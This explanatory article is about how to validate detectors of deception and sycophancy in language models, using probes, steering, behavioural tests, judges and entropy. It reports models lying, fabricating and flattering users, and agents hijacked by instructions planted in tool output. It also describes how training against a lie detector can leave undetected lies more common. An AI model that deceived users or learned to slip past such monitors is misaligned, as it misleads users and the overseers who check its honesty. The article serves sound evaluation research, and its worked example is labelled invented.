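Suppose every lie in a probe's training set follows an instruction to lie and no honest answer does. The instruction then predicts the label perfectly. A model's activations at each token carry information about the text before it, so the probe can learn to detect the instruction even if it only reads activations from the answer. A probe that did this would do very well on new instructed lies but fail on spontaneous ones, which follow no such instruction.

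Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Their best probes told the two kinds of argument apart with over 90% accuracy. They then removed the direction a probe had used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance, which took from 20 to nearly 100 rounds, depending on the model. The many directions may reflect different aspects of deception, or different aspects of arguing for something false rather than something true on request. Boxo and colleagues concede that their prompts strongly influence the results and may not capture true deception.

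Most transcripts in *Telling FIBS* avoid this problem by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" After a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is honest. The same instruction to lie can therefore precede an honest or a dishonest final reply, so a probe that detects only the instruction can't distinguish honest replies from dishonest ones.

But learning the instruction doesn't explain every failure. The probe that scored 0.54 and 0.53 on spontaneous lies was trained on pairs of pre-written answers to the same prompt, one truthful and one deceptive, so there was no difference in instructions for it to learn. It probably failed because it was trained on blatant lies and tested on subtle ones.

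### Steering and random directions

Steering showed that Claude's emotion vectors affect its behavior, but almost any large change to a model's activations might change its answer. Researchers therefore also steer with random vectors of the same size for comparison.

Luikham subtracted a deception direction from Llama's activations in scenarios where the model had made something up. This made 97% of the answers honest when the direction came from instructed lies and 86% when it came from spontaneous lies. These percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so they are imprecise, but six random directions made only 35% of the answers honest on average.

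Even 35% is high for directions with no particular meaning. Luikham selected scenarios in which a judge had scored one answer at least 50 out of 100 for fabrication, and some would probably have scored below 50 on a second attempt without any steering. Without the control, an evaluator would have attributed these changes to the deception direction too.

Random directions control for the size of the push but not for what the push represents. A direction that makes a model repeat more of its system prompt might also turn fabrications into honest answers, even though it has nothing to do with deception. Activations also vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little, so pushing along it may barely change the model's behavior. A stricter control would use directions built in the same way from unrelated labels. Tsatsos built 38 such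 directions, but used them to judge whether a safety direction had rotated unusually far between a base model and its successor.

Successful steering doesn't validate a probe. Luikham got the best steering directions from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Yet a probe for spontaneous lies at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604, and lies were easiest to detect in the answer itself. Steering also doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it lies without intervention.

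### Limits of behavioral tests

A behavioral test fits the definition of a disposition more closely than any of these other measures, and it requires no theory of what happens inside the model.

The main weakness of behavioral testing is coverage. If a chatbot never gives in to the user in $n$ independent conversations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of giving in is about $3/n$. After 300 conversations without a lapse, the true rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 lapses in a million conversations. This limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. Claude Fable 5, for example, seemed almost free of sycophancy until Botas and colleagues asked it for work that assumed a false claim was true.

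More conversations wouldn't help if the model recognizes them as tests and behaves differently for that reason. Another difficulty, as Cooney and colleagues point out, is that a single dangerous action may be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would be more informative, so they hope for detectors that can support confident claims about what a model believes. They judged the detectors they tested to be far from this, though possibly useful as one of several tools in an audit.

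Behavioral tests also depend on whoever labels the behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same 200 answers from Llama 3.1 8B under two prompts. It labeled 23.5% of the answers deceptive under the looser prompt and 30.0% under the stricter one, which also counted attempts to suggest something the facts didn't support. After training that tended to favor undetected lies over the truth, the gap widened, to 57.5% under the looser prompt and 74.0% under the stricter one. A person then labeled the disputed answers without knowing which prompt had produced which label, and agreed with the label from the stricter prompt in 28 of the 33 cases from the trained model. GPT-4o therefore missed the most lies under the looser prompt in the model that had learned to lie by omission. An evaluator who used that prompt as the criterion would have underestimated how much training had changed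 the model.

### Validation without a sure criterion

None of these measures can serve as a gold standard. Validating a lie detector is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues describe, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore check detectors only against lies they can already detect in some other way.

Researchers can still use several kinds of evidence that fail for different reasons. *Telling FIBS* accepts three grounds for saying that a model believes something. The conversation may state the fact clearly. The model may give the fact once researchers remove its reason to lie and change as little else as possible. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact. A model can overlook a fact in a conversation, and training may instill a phrase without a belief, but the same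 error is unlikely to affect all three kinds of evidence. Cooney and colleagues similarly checked whether their models used a hidden belief about the user's gender in unfamiliar tasks, such as translation. The models based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%.

Agreement between measures can even show roughly how good each one is. If three measures have independent errors, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with the trait. The first measure's correlation with the trait is then

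$$v_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}$$

Suppose that, across many chatbots, a behavioral test of sycophancy correlates at 0.42 with a probe and at 0.48 with an LLM judge, while the probe and the judge correlate at 0.56. The estimated correlations with sycophancy are 0.60 for the behavioral test, 0.70 for the probe and 0.80 for the judge.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If the probe and the judge both respond to warm wording, their correlation might rise to 0.70, and the estimates would become 0.54, 0.78 and 0.89. The shared error raises the estimates for the probe and the judge and lowers the one for the behavioral test, although the test itself hasn't changed. An evaluator checking a probe would therefore learn more from a behavioral test than from a judge that reads the same transcripts.

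When the measures disagree, the evaluator can look for a situation in which they predict different behavior. If a probe suggests that a chatbot is hiding a goal that no behavioral test has revealed, the evaluator can write scenarios in which pursuing that goal would be advantageous. If the chatbot pursues it, that is evidence for the probe, since its prediction could have failed. If it doesn't, either the probe is wrong or the scenarios didn't create the right conditions, and the evaluator needs further scenarios to tell which.

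## What a text statistic can be used for

A count of warm words might be good enough for choosing which transcripts a person reads first, but useless for deciding whether a chatbot is sycophantic. If validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, as Kane argues, the evaluator should state what the score will be used for before collecting evidence.

### Four uses and the evidence each needs

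Flagging transcripts for review is the least demanding use of a text statistic. The statistic has to pick out the behavior better than chance, and better than any simpler method, in the transcripts people will screen. Why it works doesn't matter much. If a chatbot's deceptive answers happen to be short, length works as a flag until an update makes them longer.

Ranking models on a trait requires evidence that their scores on the statistic differ because the trait differs, not because of tokenization or how verbose their developers made them. A ranking can remain stable under changes that make the scores themselves unreliable. Sühr and colleagues cite work in which image classifiers kept their order on rebuilt test sets although their accuracy changed a lot. They add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out most comparisons between companies'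 chatbots.

Tracking one model across versions avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between models, since the tokenizer often stays the same. The evaluator still needs evidence that the update didn't change the statistic for reasons unrelated to the disposition. That evidence is hard to get because a typical update changes tone, length and formatting at once.

Explaining why a model acted requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause and nothing else. Steering provided this kind of evidence for Claude's emotion vectors, but a statistic computed from a finished transcript can't. If a model writes in capital letters and then deletes a user's files, the capitals and the deletion may share a cause or be unrelated.

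### Rare behavior and false alarms

Suppose that 1% of transcripts are deceptive, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 10,000 transcripts, it flags 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is called precision. With $\pi$ for the share of transcripts that are deceptive, it is

$$\frac{\pi \,\text{TPR}}{\pi \,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.075$$

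where TPR is the share of deceptive transcripts that the detector catches and FPR the share of honest ones that it flags.

This could be a good result for screening. Reviewers read 1,070 transcripts instead of 10,000 and find 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. That is about one in every 13 they read, compared with one in 100 if they read at random. But a flag alone is weak grounds for an accusation, because more than 92% of flags are wrong. For 95% of flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 4 in 10,000 honest transcripts.

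A real detector can have a respectable AUROC and still raise mostly false alerts when the behavior it detects is rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied records of AI agents, some of which had followed malicious instructions planted in the output of their tools. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct.

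*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) holds that a detector's true- and false-positive rates carry over from one pool of cases to another, while its precision does not. But even the rates carry over only if the new pool has the same mix of easy and hard cases. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions designed to be difficult. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were difficult.

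How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of phone fraud, where more false alarms may be justified if a flag prompts a call back to the customer before a large transfer than if it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only high-stakes moments, where attacks are more common. If the evaluator in the first example screened only conversations where the chatbot had something to gain by lying, and 10% of those were deceptive, precision would rise from 7.5% to 47%. This assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful because honest answers in awkward situations are probably hard to classify.

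Another option is to pass the flagged transcripts to an LLM judge. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had judges look for manipulation in chatbot replies, such as false claims of expertise. When told which kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies. A judge this accurate would keep about 70 of the 80 deceptive transcripts and 99 of the 990 honest ones, so 42% of the remaining flags would be right. The share would be lower if the judge and the statistic make the same mistakes. Srivastav and colleagues found that simple text classifiers often flagged harmless replies that shared only vocabulary or style with manipulative ones, and a judge might wrongly flag some of the same replies.

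### Measurement invariance

An evaluator who compares scores from two models assumes measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues explain with the standard model of a test score:

$$X = \alpha + \lambda\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ the trait, and $\varepsilon$ random noise. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the score rises with the trait, and the intercept $\alpha$ is the score when the trait is at zero. If two models have the same $\lambda$ but different $\alpha$, a one-point rise in score reflects the same change in the trait for both, but equal scores reflect different levels of the trait. If $\lambda$ also differs, changes in score aren't comparable either.

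A test can appear reliable without validly measuring a model's dispositions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews studies that gave human personality questionnaires to language models. In one, the items agreed well with one another, the usual sign of a reliable scale, but the answers lacked the structure found in people's answers. In Liu and Cohan's study, the confidence behind a given hedge shifted between question sets, so hedges are not a dependable measure either.

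### Why tokenizers make perplexity incomparable

A model's perplexity on a text depends partly on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give a 60-byte text the same probability, 1 in $2^{60}$. One model's tokenizer cuts the text into 20 tokens, for an average of 3 bits per token and a perplexity of $2^3 = 8$. The other's cuts it into 15 tokens, for an average of 4 bits per token and a perplexity of $2^4 = 16$. *Ask a Local* (2025) points out that averaging over tokens favors models that split words into more pieces, because the second half of a word is usually easy to guess from the first. Average token entropy has the same problem.

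The usual remedy is to count bytes, which don't depend on the tokenizer. *zip2zip* (2025) gives the conversion:

$$\text{byte-level perplexity} = \text{PPL}^{1/\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the average number of bytes per token. In the example, $8^{1/3}$ and $16^{1/4}$ are both 2, so the two models tie, as they should. Many papers report the logarithm of this number, bits per byte, and call it independent of the tokenizer.

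Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that a model's bits per byte depends partly on its tokenizer. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. If its tokens are single bytes, it needs 8 bits per byte. If it has 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each, it needs 16 bits per token, or only 4 bits per byte. The second model scores better without having learned anything, because its tokenizer was built from common strings of text. In a comparison of two released tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, this advantage came to 0.88 bits per byte.

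It can be proved that no metric has all three desirable properties, which are giving the best score only to the true distribution of text, scoring identical predictions identically, and making untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third. It is still the right measure of how much probability a model and its tokenizer together give a text, but it can't show how much of the result is due to the model.

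A model's log loss on a text is weak evidence of what the model would choose. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the log loss on the right answer into two parts, one for giving any of the listed options and one for picking the right option among them. Across 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly shifted the first part, which has no effect on accuracy.

### Shifts caused by post-training

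A model and its successor may not be comparable even if they share a tokenizer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The branching factor is the exponential of the average token entropy and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. For example, a fall from 5 to 2 would lower the entropy from 1.61 to 0.69 nats.

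Much of the drop in branching factor after post-training seems to be a matter of style. When Yang and colleagues started a base model's answer with a few words typical of a chatbot, its branching factor also dropped quickly. The model's weights hadn't changed, so this drop can't have come from a change in its dispositions. The researchers suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contained.

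An evaluator who takes high entropy as a sign of deception could mistake a more deceptive model for a more honest one. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on nearly 22,000 unethical answers. Its entropy fell in all 13 conditions that they could compare fairly, whether the prompt asked for a true answer or a false one. But when shown two of its own answers to an ethical dilemma and asked to predict which it would give, the model chose the deceptive one 48% of the time, up from 9% before the training.

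To test for invariance, an evaluator can give both versions the same prompts, label the answers, and compare the statistic separately for deceptive and honest ones. In an invented example, the old version's entropy averages 1.00 nats for honest answers and 1.20 for deceptive ones, while the new version's averages are 0.70 and 0.90. Deceptive answers still average 0.20 nats more than honest ones, but the baseline has dropped by 0.30. If the share of deceptive answers triples from 10% to 30%, the lower baseline still makes the overall average fall by about a quarter, from 1.02 to 0.76.

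A new cutoff would fix this case, because only the baseline moved. If the gap had changed too, the evaluator would have to fully revalidate the statistic. Keeping the old cutoff can produce many more false positives. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of the tools an agent had used, as if all of them were new, one detector's false-positive rate at its original cutoff rose from 19% to 66%.

### When a statistic becomes a training target

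Training a model against a statistic that predicts bad behavior may not change the behavior, because a statistic is usually easier to change than the trait. For example, if a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.5 bits. A penalty on entropy could change these to about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, which lowers the entropy to 1.25 bits but leaves the top token the same. If the software always picks the top token, and the same thing happens at every step, the model will write exactly the same text as before, including any lies.

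A model can still learn to pass a better detector without changing its behavior, though this is harder. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied training in which a lie detector decides which answers go to a more careful labeler. They track the undetected deception rate, which is the share of all answers that are deceptive and missed by the detector. They measure it at a fixed cutoff, regardless of the cutoff used in training. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 answers are lies before training and the detector flags 240 of them. After training, 140 are lies and the detector flags 20. The number of flagged lies has fallen by 92%, but the number of undetected lies has doubled from 60 to 120, and the detector now catches 14% of lies instead of 80%.

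False positives also do damage. One version of the training penalizes flagged answers without further review, so a truthful answer that resembles a lie gets the same penalty as a lie. A developer who used a count of hedges to flag answers in this way could teach a chatbot to stop admitting doubt.

Choosing between finished models has the same effect, but weaker. A company that trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest warm words has selected for that count, even if it never used the count in training. The safest course is to keep at least one measure, preferably a behavioral test, out of both training and selection and use it only to check the result.

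### A worked validation: does high entropy indicate deception?

An online shop wants to screen its chatbot's answers for deception and considers flagging those with high entropy. The numbers in this example are invented.

The shop starts by defining the trait. The chatbot has documents that list the defects of certain products and instructions to promote those products. An answer is deceptive if it denies or hides a defect that the chatbot reports correctly without the sales instructions. If the chatbot also gets the defect wrong without them, the answer is an honest mistake. The prompts also have to resemble what customers ask. Freiesleben calls this content validity and says researchers should settle it before checking correlations with other tests.

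The shop collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts. Two people label the answers without seeing the entropy, and they agree well (kappa 0.82). They find 300 deceptive answers, 100 honest mistakes and 600 correct answers. Average token entropy separates the deceptive answers from the other 700 with an AUROC of 0.74.

Before going further, the shop writes down what else could produce that figure:

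- The deceptive answers are shorter, averaging 80 tokens against 140. Yang and colleagues found that entropy tends to fall as an answer goes on, so short answers should have a higher average.
- Honest answers often copy a specification list, which is easy to predict.
- Some products may invite both lies and unpredictable wording.
- Entropy may rise whenever the chatbot has no settled answer, whether or not it is lying.

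To control for length and format, the shop compares each deceptive answer to honest ones that have the same layout and nearly the same number of tokens. The AUROC drops to 0.63.

The identical-prompt controls compare answers to the same prompt. For 60 of the prompts, the chatbot lied in some of its ten answers and not in others. The product, question and instructions are the same within each prompt, so they cannot explain a difference between its answers. In this comparison, the AUROC falls to 0.56 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.61), slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

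High entropy seems to go with answers the chatbot is unsure of, including some of its lies. Among answers of similar length, entropy separates honest mistakes from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.70, but it doesn't separate lies from honest mistakes (AUROC 0.46, interval 0.38 to 0.54).

Entropy can still be used as a flag, because a flag can exploit length and layout as long as they keep predicting deception. For screening, it should be compared with simpler measures on ordinary, unmatched answers. The shop trains a word-count baseline on some products and tests every measure on others, so that the baseline can't rely on the name of a faulty kettle. It then repeats the test on the chatbot's next version, on another company's chatbot, and on a different task, in which the original chatbot reports on refunds it has processed. The table gives the invented AUROCs.

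| Tested on | Entropy | Length | Word counts | Word counts and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, new products | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Next version | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Another company's chatbot | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Original chatbot, refund reports | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

On the original chatbot, entropy is worse than word counts at detecting lies, and combining the two works no better than word counts alone. In the other company's chatbot, lies have lower entropy than honest answers. The effect of false-answer instructions on entropy similarly differed between Qwen and GPT-OSS. The original entropy cutoff also fails on the next version of the chatbot. The shop set it to flag 20% of honest answers, but it now flags 6% because the update made all the answers more predictable.

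The word counts also generalize poorly to other datasets, which is a common result. A word-frequency detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one set of agent records had an AUROC of 0.999 on new records from that set and 0.52 on records from another benchmark. Each benchmark's wording reflected how its makers had generated the data.

The shop should reject the claim that high entropy indicates deception. The relation mostly disappears when length, format and prompt are the same, and it reverses in another model. The shop therefore can't use entropy to rank chatbots by honesty, track deception across versions, or explain why the chatbot lied.

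Entropy can be used to flag lies by the original chatbot, but there is no point because word counts work better. If 1% of real answers are deceptive and the shop accepts flags on 20% of honest ones, entropy would catch about 53% of the lies, and 2.6% of its flags would be right. Word counts would catch about 64%, with 3.1% of flags right. The shop could use word counts to choose which answers its staff read, but only for this version of the chatbot and for questions about products.

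The evidence does support a more modest use of entropy, which is to choose which of this chatbot's product answers to review. The least predictable answers are more often mistaken, so the shop can send them to someone who checks them against the documents. It should compare answers of similar length, keep the sampling settings fixed, and run the test again after every update.
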